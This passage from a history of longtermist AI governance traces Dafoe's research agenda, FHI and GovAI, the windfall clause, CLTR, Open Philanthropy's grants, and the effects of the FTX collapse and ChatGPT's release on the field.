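Two years after the agenda, in an essay also titled *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) explained how he expected such research to make a difference. He wrote mainly for longtermists and wanted to change how many of them thought about the problem. They usually started from a single superintelligent system, or a few, a scenario Dafoe thought important but too narrow. The world might instead contain many different AI systems and services, with none in overall control. AI might also resemble electricity or the steam engine, a technology with so many uses that it changes economies and armies even if no single system is very powerful.

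These possibilities bring different kinds of risk. *Misuse* occurs when someone uses AI unethically, for example to commit a crime. An *accident* is unintended harm from a system whose developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented it. In both cases, a particular person or group could have avoided the harm with better motives, more care or more skill. *Structural risks* come from how a technology changes the situation in which everybody acts. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, though it is hard to blame any one inventor or driver for them.

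AI could create a structural risk of nuclear war if better sensors and image analysis allowed one country to find another's hidden missiles. The second country might then fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. This could happen even if every system worked as its designers intended and nobody wanted a war. An arms-control agreement might remove the danger, but safer engineering would not. Dafoe calls such conditions existential risk factors, because they make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. He compares working on them to reducing smoking, which can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy.

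If the main danger is a superintelligent agent from one laboratory, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. But if much of the danger is structural, the field also needs people who understand nuclear strategy, competition law, labour markets and many other subjects. Dafoe therefore wanted longtermists to build a "Metropolis" with dense connections to other fields, not an isolated "Island". By this argument, longtermists have reason to work on subjects that other policy specialists already consider important.

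Dafoe then describes two models of how research creates value. On the *product model*, the value lies in written answers to specific questions. This suits research on a COVID-19 vaccine, where the aim is a usable vaccine. On the *field-building model*, most of the value comes from the effects on people who take part. They gain expertise, meet others who work on the problem, earn credibility and move into positions where they can advise decision-makers. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from such effects and the rest from the research product.

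His main evidence is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have planned for, such as Soviet espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the American officials. A blueprint from the 1930s would have been useless by then, but experts who had spent years on the problem and had the negotiators' trust could still have helped.

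The example supports preparation in general more than it supports the figure of 80%, for which Dafoe gives no calculation. The field-building model is also hard to test, because a report that persuades nobody may still have trained its author. Dafoe thought researchers should concentrate on producing good work anyway, much as governments award science grants on merit but justify them by their wider benefits. One benefit he lists is prestige for people with "thoughtful perspectives on long-term risks from AI". So a report on an ordinary policy subject could serve a longtermist purpose even if its argument had nothing to do with the far future.

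### Three early outputs and their premises

The programme's first widely read publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), combined the findings of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford with later research. The workshop brought together specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report's 26 authors included staff of FHI, OpenAI and FHI's sister centre in Cambridge, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank.

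Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They argued mainly that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks in general more precise and harder to trace. In spear phishing, for instance, a criminal studies a victim and writes a personal message to trick them into revealing a password. This takes work, so criminals have to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. With AI they could send many convincing ones. Brundage and colleagues also described physical attacks with swarms of small drones, and political uses such as forged videos and mass surveillance.

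"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers consider possible misuse when choosing what to work on. It also suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks before publishing, which went against the field's custom of openness. Its conclusions rest on expert judgement and invented scenarios, with no measurements of how much AI helped attackers. Its authors still disagreed about many points and did not settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in the long run.

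None of this depends on longtermism. Brundage and colleagues even set aside races between developers, the subject closest to FHI's earlier work, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". The Future of Life Institute, part of the safety camp, helped fund the report with a grant. But the lead author also drew on a different tradition. In a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, Brundage (2019) connected AI governance with responsible research and innovation, an approach from science policy in which researchers are expected to anticipate the social effects of their work.

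The programme's report on China, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), followed in March 2018, eight months after the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI. Ding used his own translations of Chinese documents, statistics on the AI industry and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. He set out to correct four beliefs: that China's planning for AI began with the 2017 plan, that the central government directed everything, that China was winning an arms race, and that people in China hardly discussed AI ethics and safety. Local governments had made their own plans, and companies, universities and ministries were pursuing their own interests. A book from the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent called for "strong regulations" on AI.

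Ding compared the two countries' strength in AI using an index of four drivers of progress: computer chips, data, research and the commercial AI industry. For each driver, he estimated each country's share of the world total. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the scores to be equal. Ding warned that the index was a first estimate based on rough proxies, so the ratio of about two to one means more than the exact scores.

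A trade official with no interest in future generations could use all of these findings. They also mattered to people who worried about a race between the United States and China, because American leaders who wrongly believed that China was about to overtake them might cut precautions to go faster. Evidence that the American lead was larger than people thought could make a race less dangerous.

### The windfall clause

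The third output took up Dafoe's idea of agreeing to share wealth before anyone has it. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the proposal in a full report with the same title. According to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry, the idea came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

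The payment schedule works like an income tax, but its brackets are based on a company's profits as a share of world economic output. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, which is about 1.9% of that year's world output of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

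| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Amount in this bracket | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profits. If it made only $300 billion in the same year, it would owe 1% of the $32 billion above the threshold, or $320 million. By making small payments like this, a company would show that it meant to keep its promise, before it owed much larger sums. No rate is higher than 50%, so a company always gains by earning more.

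O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would cost a company little. Their example is a company with a 1% chance of reaching these profits by 2060, which would then owe the same amount every year. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost today at $649 million in 2010 dollars. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in cash that year, measured in the same dollars. The low expected cost also matters in American law, since courts judge a company's gifts by what its managers could reasonably expect at the time. For example, Facebook's 2005 grant of share options to Mark Zuckerberg eventually brought him over $5.3 billion, but it was reasonable pay when the company was worth about $100 million.

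One objection is that governments should tax such profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but a voluntary clause needs only the consent of individual companies, and it could send money to countries whose governments have no power to tax them. Evasion is a more serious problem. It is easy to make a promise that will probably never apply, but a company that owed $488 billion a year would have a very strong reason to look for loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues say that careful drafting could solve part of this problem, but that the clause probably cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks its commitments.

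The academic paper gives four reasons for the clause, none of which requires longtermism: helping people who lose their jobs, reducing inequality, keeping societies stable and encouraging companies to develop AI for the common good. *FHI Report*, the version for effective altruists, adds another reason: an AI serving mainly its owners' shareholders might permanently lock in their interests, and so "drastically curtail" humanity's potential without killing anyone. The windfall clause has the closest connection to longtermism of the three outputs, because its supporters defended the same payment schedule on explicitly longtermist grounds to one audience and on ordinary economic grounds to another.

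### Advice on careers in AI policy

The network was also encouraging people to enter the field before there were many jobs in it. In 2017 Brundage wrote a guide to working in AI policy and strategy for 80,000 Hours. That September, Flynn wrote about such careers on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the field was held back less by a shortage of willing people than by problems so tangled that few newcomers could do useful research on them, and by institutions with little capacity to take newcomers on. He thought the field most needed people who could turn a vague worry into separate questions that others could answer, which he called disentanglement research. He encouraged anyone with that talent to start immediately, and advised others to build expertise and experience that the field could use later.

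Dafoe's agenda did some of this disentangling, since a specialist in public opinion or arms control could find a suitable question in it without first working out the whole problem. Even so, Dafoe warned that a newcomer might need several months to get up to speed. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2018 (*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*), he told listeners not to search for the most neglected problem with the greatest effect. He suggested they watch some talks from effective altruism conferences, then consider their background, their interests and which community of scholars or policymakers they would feel comfortable in. Someone who took this advice could spend a career in a government department or a defence think tank, among people who had never heard of longtermism.

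### Open Philanthropy's grants to Oxford and Georgetown

Open Philanthropy paid for much of the capacity that Flynn had found missing. According to Sandberg, it gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together the grants came to more than three times what FHI's main backers had given in its first eleven years. The 2018 donation was the largest Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received. FHI could spend the money freely, and it soon started a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. Its staff grew to about 40 before the pandemic.

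The grants supported all of FHI's work, including biosecurity and philosophy, so they do not show how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI governance. FHI left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process new appointments and later froze hiring. The European Research Council had also awarded €2 million for a project on decision-making under extreme uncertainty. But Open Philanthropy gave far more, and Sandberg describes it as a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission".

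The connection was personal as well as financial. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had commented on Dafoe's agenda, and Helen Toner was working at Open Philanthropy when she co-wrote the report on malicious use. The same small group of people accounts for both the grants and the working ties, so the two are not independent evidence of FHI's place in the safety camp.

Open Philanthropy's largest investment in AI policy in these years was $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Georgetown University launched in Washington in January 2019. This was nearly three times the two FHI grants combined. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, had once worked at FHI and had since run IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Toner became its director of strategy. The centre studied subjects such as computer chips, the supply of AI specialists and China's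 technology policy, and wrote for national security officials, who could use its findings whatever they thought about the far future. Some GovAI researchers later worked there.

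## 2019 to 2022: new organisations in a community of about sixty people

In 2019 FHI was still the main home of longtermist AI governance, and Dafoe's group was growing into the institute's largest team. By the end of 2022 GovAI had left the university, FHI had lost many of its researchers, and several newer organisations were doing similar work outside Oxford.

### GovAI leaves the university

GovAI became independent in June 2021 because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment there. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's notice to the effective altruism community, gives this as the immediate cause. It adds that GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit to support "the longtermist AI governance community".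 A nonprofit would cost much less to administer, and most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

Sandberg wrote three years later that GovAI left to escape restrictions imposed by the administrators of Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which FHI belonged. The two accounts are compatible, since Dafoe's new job explains the timing and the wish for less bureaucracy helps explain why GovAI did not regret losing its Oxford status. GovAI also had a reason to be tactful in 2021, because several of the people setting up the nonprofit still worked at FHI and needed the university's approval to take part.

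One reader of the notice saw a conflict of interest in having a DeepMind employee help to lead GovAI while it studied regulation, because Alphabet owns DeepMind and regulation of AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI replied that it would continue to work on regulation, and that anyone with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision concerned. It described its earlier policy work as cautious and said that it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. Dafoe was originally going to be co-leader, but when GovAI relaunched in October he was its president, with an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel ran it as acting director. GovAI's website said that it did not currently accept funding from private companies. A commenter on the notice also suggested that GovAI should need its whole board's consent before taking money from any source outside effective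 altruism, apparently not seeing effective altruist donors as a similar threat to its independence.

GovAI stayed close to its old colleagues after leaving Oxford. It started with nine core staff and 18 affiliates, in the same building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre temporarily acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money on its behalf. Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI. The advisory board consisted of Dafoe, Toby Ord, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. GovAI advertised for research fellows from a range of disciplines who "care deeply about the long-run impacts of AI".

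GovAI's money came from the same network. Garfinkel reported that GovAI had raised $3.8 million in 2021, and thanked Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous donor. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million by July 2022 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's grant programme, had given over $600,000. GovAI had gained more freedom to hire and raise funds, but it no longer had a university to support it if these donors stopped giving.

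GovAI's research was more varied than its funding. In 2021 its researchers published a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, a review of the legal powers the US government could use to influence AI, and a study of the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after 1945. Anton Korinek, who led its work on economics, wrote with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz about how poorer countries could cope with automation. A paper on how AI systems might learn to cooperate with people and each other led to a new $15 million foundation on that subject. This mix was close to the "Metropolis" that Dafoe had recommended, in which longtermists work alongside specialists who may not share their reasons for studying AI.

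### The freeze at FHI and its closure

In 2020, before GovAI left, the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, but by June 2022 the number had fallen to its 2017 level. Many of its junior researchers went to other organisations, some of them new, so the freeze weakened FHI but also helped to spread its people and ideas.

FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. They invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had both approved it. Ough reports a more serious case from the first wave of COVID-19, when Jan Kulveit wanted to extend the forecasting project he led at FHI to the whole world, to warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered the money, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult,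 partly because Kulveit needed to hire software engineers from outside, and the extension never happened. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freezes were meant to throttle FHI's work.

Others who had worked there thought FHI had caused much of the trouble itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the man once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the proper process or told the right person. The head of administration later gave up part of an Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought FHI was right to defend its intellectual independence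 but wasted goodwill on matters that had little to do with that independence. He accepted that in later years relations may have become too bad for his approach to work.

The faculty's grievances were mostly small. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay the monthly charges for a visitor's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. The two also differed in values, since the faculty judged research by papers in prestigious journals while FHI cared more about ideas that might improve the world. By then FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

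FHI's attempts to repair its relationship with Oxford made it worse. FHI persuaded Open Philanthropy to ask the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, which the university did not appreciate. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter to Bostrom. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

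In January 2023 Bostrom apologised publicly for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university gave a lack of capacity to manage FHI as its reason and denied any connection with the email. In its public statement, the university said only that it regularly reviewed how best to organise research.

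The insiders' criticism is persuasive because Sandberg concedes much of it, even though he was sad to see FHI close. He writes that FHI did too little to build a stable relationship with the faculty and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that Greaves and MacAskill helped to set up, also worked on effective altruist questions in the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Ough considers it more conventionally academic than FHI. The faculty evidently tolerated longtermist philosophy, so its quarrel with FHI is weak evidence that Oxford had rejected the ideas. But lapses such as forgotten SIM cards do not explain a hiring freeze that lasted for years, and the university has never fully explained its decision.

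### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The founders of CLTR, first called Alpenglow, came from the civil service. Angus Mercer, a lawyer, had been head of external affairs at the UK's Department for International Development, where he also wrote the minister's speeches, according to *Angus Mercer*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), FHI's sister centre in Cambridge. CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther* reports that his co-founder had worked in seven government departments and helped start HIPE, a grassroots group for civil servants. Mercer and Dannreuther wanted to connect ministers and officials with academics who studied long-term dangers. In *About*, CLTR says that politicians are so constantly occupied with immediate problems that they neglect more important ones. It names effective altruism's interest in important, neglected and tractable problems as one of its inspirations,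 along with corporate risk management and civil service reform.

An early grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement or serve several of its causes. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $100,000 for CLTR, in a round that also paid for student groups, a German podcast and books for successful young mathematicians and scientists in the Czech Republic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave much more, over $2.8 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. A private foundation concerned with impact investing and with poorer countries, a donor less typical of this network, gave more than £1 million.

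CLTR hired its first two employees from the same circles. Jess Whittlestone, who became head of AI policy in March 2022, had been a senior researcher at CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and had advised the government's Office for AI. Gabriella Overödder, the operations manager, had run Effective Altruism Sweden and worked as a contractor for the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. CLTR expected to have a team of six by the summer.

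CLTR made its name with *Future Proof*, a report of June 2021 on how the UK could prepare for extreme risks. Its eleven authors came from nearly every British organisation in this account:

- Mercer and Dannreuther from CLTR
- Ord, Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett from FHI
- Markus Anderljung from GovAI, and Jade Leung, who had been at the launch of Dafoe's Oxford programme
- Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield from Cambridge
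- Sam Hilton, who worked with a parliamentary group on future generations.

Six of them wrote the chapter on AI: Ord, Mercer, Dannreuther, Whittlestone, Leung and Anderljung. They recommended, among other things, that the UK commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the weapons. An error there could start a war, and leaders may have only minutes to notice it. A government could accept this small, specific request without believing that AI will ever become superintelligent, and it would lose little if AI turned out to be less dangerous than the six feared.

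CLTR's language suited its audience. EA Funds recorded the purpose of its grant as improving the UK's resilience to "existential and global catastrophic risks", but the title of *Future Proof* uses "extreme risks", a term that CLTR applies to any high-impact threat with global reach, including COVID-19. Officials who had just lived through a pandemic needed no philosophical argument to see why such threats mattered. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

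CLTR's founders had careers in government, and its best-known AI recommendation did not depend on any theory about future generations. But its largest known donor, its co-authors and its first employees all tied it closely to the people who had built FHI and GovAI.

### Rethink Priorities and the Legal Priorities Project

Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was already well known among effective altruists for its surveys of the movement. The Infrastructure Fund gave it $248,300 in the same round as CLTR's grant, mainly to employ nine research interns on various causes. Together the two grants made up more than a quarter of the money in that round. The fund's managers praised Rethink Priorities for growing quickly while maintaining the quality of its work, and hoped it could train junior researchers. Rethink Priorities also built a team on AI governance and strategy, from which IAPS later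 emerged. This team grew inside an organisation that effective altruists had set up to answer their own questions, whereas GovAI had begun as an academic research group and CLTR as a link to government.

The Legal Priorities Project applied the same method to law. In its research agenda of January 2021, the project asked which legal questions mattered most from a longtermist point of view. The agenda covered AI, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and what longtermists call s-risks, the possibility of suffering on an enormous scale. Christoph Winter led the ten authors, who included two GovAI affiliates, Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett. O'Keefe had been the lead author of the windfall clause. The project later concentrated on AI and renamed itself the Institute for Law and AI.

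Some of the new organisations drew on the same people. O'Keefe wrote for two of them, and Whittlestone moved from one to another. Counting institutes, reports or advisory boards would therefore have made the field seem much larger than it was.

### About sixty people

In January 2022 Sam Clarke, who had surveyed opinion on AI risk with Schuett and another GovAI member, published a guide to the field for newcomers. Clarke guessed that around 60 people were working on AI governance because of its very long-term effects. The guide named eleven organisations where people did this research, including FHI, GovAI, CSER, DeepMind, OpenAI and Rethink Priorities.

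Clarke described their work as a chain that runs from abstract questions to the details of government. The table sets out its stages.

| Stage | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy research | Work out which broad goals would make advanced AI go better | Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive |
| Tactics research | Design plans for reaching those goals | The windfall clause, intended to weaken the incentive to race |
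| Policy development | Turn a plan into a precise request | A commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems |
| Advocacy | Decide who should put the request to whom, and when | CLTR's approach to the UK government |
| Implementation | Put the policy into practice | Work by civil servants or company staff |

The first stage matters because its answers can change all the later ones. If transformative AI is coming soon, there is little point in slowly training a large field of experts. The later stages also have to inform the earlier ones, since a researcher who knows nothing about politics may spend a year on a plan that no minister could adopt. Clarke thought policy work should mostly aim to build general abilities, such as monitoring AI development, until people knew more about the dangers.

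Field-building, which included fellowships, online courses, research agendas and introductory reading for students, did not fit on the chain. Clarke also counted effective altruism's general recruitment as field-building. The whole scheme was largely aspirational. One commenter on the guide doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

According to Clarke, the community's concerns and culture varied by location. People around San Francisco were more worried about AI systems with the wrong goals, and were culturally closer to Silicon Valley and the rationalists. Those in Britain tended to worry about a wider range of causes. People in Washington had more in common with the rest of the capital's policy world. Their main institution was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had funded.

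Clarke agreed with another reader of the guide, who objected that its examples came from many people who were not motivated by longtermism or existential risk at all. The reader thought that very few staff at the Georgetown centre had those motives, that more did at DeepMind and OpenAI, though still a minority, and that only a few bodies, such as FHI and Open Philanthropy's AI team, consisted mostly or entirely of such people.

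The objection affects how to read the list of organisations, but not the estimate of 60, which counted people by their motives. Longtermists had put the Georgetown centre on their map because they found its research on computer chips useful. Treating the map as a membership list would therefore mean counting dozens of security analysts who had never joined the movement.

### Muehlhauser on the lack of strategic clarity

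In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote that the field lacked "strategic clarity", which he saw as its main weakness. Longtermists wanted humanity to come through the arrival of transformative AI safely, but they did not know which *intermediate goals* would make that more likely. These are goals people can pursue now, such as a licensing law, a treaty or slower development.

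Even a plausible goal might do harm. Funding a campaign to slow AI down, for example, would help if researchers used the extra time to make systems safer, but it could do harm if the most careful developers slowed down and a reckless one overtook them. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other experienced people in the field. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe and how such a catastrophe was most likely to happen. He suspected that there was even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field now had more experienced people.

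Since about 2015, this had been one of three obstacles that kept Open Philanthropy from spending as much as it wanted on AI governance. Another was the shortage of longtermists. Rethink Priorities' 2019 survey had found that 40% of effective altruists put the long-term future first, and a separate estimate put the number of active effective altruists at about 6,500. Multiplying the two gives 2,600, and Muehlhauser settled on "a few thousand" worldwide, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States alone. Very few of these longtermists had the skills or interest to work on AI policy.

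Open Philanthropy could not easily get round the shortage by hiring other experts to find out which goals were worth pursuing. Muehlhauser had found it hard to define research projects that would settle this unless the researchers themselves thought about the problem as longtermists. A specialist in arms control, for example, might write an excellent history of inspections without addressing the point on which a longtermist's decision depended. With clearer goals, Open Philanthropy could have paid anyone who pursued them effectively, whatever their philosophy, but finding those goals seemed to require the people who were in short supply.

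### How uncertainty shaped the grants

Open Philanthropy would fund a project only if it expected enough benefit for each dollar, and that was hard to show for a goal that might be harmful. It therefore preferred grants that would be useful under many assumptions. Some paid for research on how AI might develop and which goals made sense. Others supported the few goals that Muehlhauser considered clearly worthwhile, such as certain kinds of alignment research and making people aware of how hard it is to be sure a complex AI system is safe. The rest went on scholarships, careers advice and professional networks, and on training and advice for people who might later influence important decisions.

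The shortage of longtermists affected who received grants. Muehlhauser, the programme head at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the vast majority of his AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. Open Philanthropy made these grants from a longtermist budget and for longtermist reasons, but the funding alone does not show that a recipient shared those reasons.

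Because nobody could be confident about what to ask governments for, Muehlhauser suggested that individual longtermists spend years becoming credible and well placed while continuing to study the problem. They would then be ready for what he called "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people would make the most important decisions. If it came before 2100, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060. The decisions would probably fall to technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to the companies with the most computing power, and perhaps to some chip makers. Open Philanthropy had created a Technology Policy Fellowship for people who might want a policy career in Washington but knew little about how policy is made.

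Muehlhauser's advice gave longtermists a reason to take ordinary government jobs even when they had no immediate longtermist project. It might therefore be impossible to tell from their daily work why they had chosen it. He wanted them to deserve their reputation for credibility, so he was recommending real public service. But a critic could reasonably ask whether their employers knew about the longer-term plan.

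One commenter who had helped governments with long-term planning thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic. Planners in forestry and risk management routinely deal with distant, uncertain outcomes. They list possible goals, describe several futures and test each policy against them, and the commenter had seen hardly any longtermists do this. Staff at GovAI, CSER and other organisations had all told the commenter that nobody was doing such policy research and that somebody else should. The commenter proposed starting with an obvious goal, making sure the people in charge would be well equipped to make good decisions when the time came. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work without publishing it, but it usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree. Even the proposed goal was disputed, in some cases because people doubted it would matter much.

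The commenter had the better case on one point, because outsiders could not learn from private work or find its mistakes, and a newcomer would naturally conclude that it did not exist. The field could also make progress without full agreement, as long as groups with different plans did not undermine one another. *Future Proof* had already made at least one recommendation that people with very different fears about AI could support.

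Rethink Priorities tried to find out what the field as a whole believed. In October and November 2022 it sent a survey to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. The survey asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and which others they would add. It also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good results, as well as when they expected such AI and how likely they thought it was to cause an existential catastrophe. Rethink Priorities announced the survey in March 2023 and offered the results to readers who requested access.

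The number of goals is a sign of how unsettled the field still was seven years after FHI began hiring people to work on policy. The invitation list was nearly four times as long as Clarke's estimate of the community. Growth during 2022 may explain part of the difference, but the two figures also measure different things, because Clarke counted people who worked on AI governance for the sake of the very long term, while Rethink Priorities invited people for their knowledge of the subject.

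## 2022 to 2024: the FTX collapse, ChatGPT and entry into government

The network lost one of its richest donors when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, which brought the network an audience in government.

### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had said he would give away most of his fortune. In February 2022 the company's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million of this went to AI and $34 million to effective altruism itself. GovAI, by comparison, had raised $3.8 million in all of 2021. The fund also gave more than a hundred people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars for grants they could propose, and it usually decided on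 their proposals within 72 hours.

The fund's leaders resigned on the day of the bankruptcy. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2022), they said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business and would probably be unable to honour many of their grants. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Some researchers never received the money they had expected, while others tried to repay their grants without waiting to be ordered to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023).

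The Legal Priorities Project, a governance group, lost its largest known donor, the Future Fund. By July 2022 the fund had given it nearly $1.2 million, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds together had given it less than $400,000. The project spent about $1.1 million in 2022, roughly what the fund had given it, and then set out to raise at least that much for 2023. It survived and, renamed the Institute for Law & AI, had 28 staff by the end of 2025.

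The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a technical safety group, had a $1.25 million grant from FTX and had spent little of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside and planned to return it, though it might reconsider if, for example, the customers got their money back some other way. Other donors were willing to fill the gap, which made the decision easier than for a group that had already spent the money on salaries.

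Groups that FTX had not funded also had to wait for grants. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist funding commitments, including those on AI, while it decided how much stricter its grant standards should be now that the field had less money.

The collapse also changed GovAI's legal position. Its fiscal sponsor, the legal organisation behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, was by then called Effective Ventures and also housed 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Effective Ventures paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures then announced that its projects would become independent, partly because the crisis had exposed the drawbacks of keeping so many of them in one legal structure. GovAI completed its move in 2024. Its departure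 isn't evidence of a break with effective altruism, because the Centre for Effective Altruism had to leave Effective Ventures as well.

The scandal damaged the movement's name because Bankman-Fried had made effective altruism part of his public image. MacAskill had encouraged him, when he was a student, to earn money to donate, and later advised the Future Fund. People in policy now had a practical reason to avoid the label, whatever they believed. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project wanted to mitigate existential risk and promote the flourishing of future generations. Now called LawAI, it describes its aims in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) as security, welfare and the rule of law. The change may reflect the FTX collapse, but it may also reflect the project's focus on AI, which began earlier in 2022, and its wish to reach more policymakers.

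### ChatGPT and the demand for advice

ChatGPT let ministers and their advisers try a general-purpose AI system for themselves. Governments soon had to decide whether companies should test such systems before releasing them, what the companies should report and who should check the results. Few civil servants had worked on these questions, but researchers at GovAI and CLTR and their colleagues in Cambridge had studied them for years.

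Academics and civil-rights groups knew a great deal about discrimination, privacy and automated decisions, and computer scientists knew how the models worked. Far fewer people had thought about how a government might deal with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or how it could use the supply of AI chips to enforce a rule. Ten months before ChatGPT's release, Clarke estimated that 60 longtermists worked in AI governance. Because this small group had several years' start, it could get a hearing that it would not have had in an older field such as nuclear policy.

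Interest in joining the field accelerated sharply. Applications for GovAI's three-month fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). More of the applicants were now mid-career or later. GovAI could take only 36 fellows that year. The shortage of willing newcomers that had worried Muehlhauser in 2021 was over, though most of the new applicants may not have been longtermists.

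### The launch of IAPS

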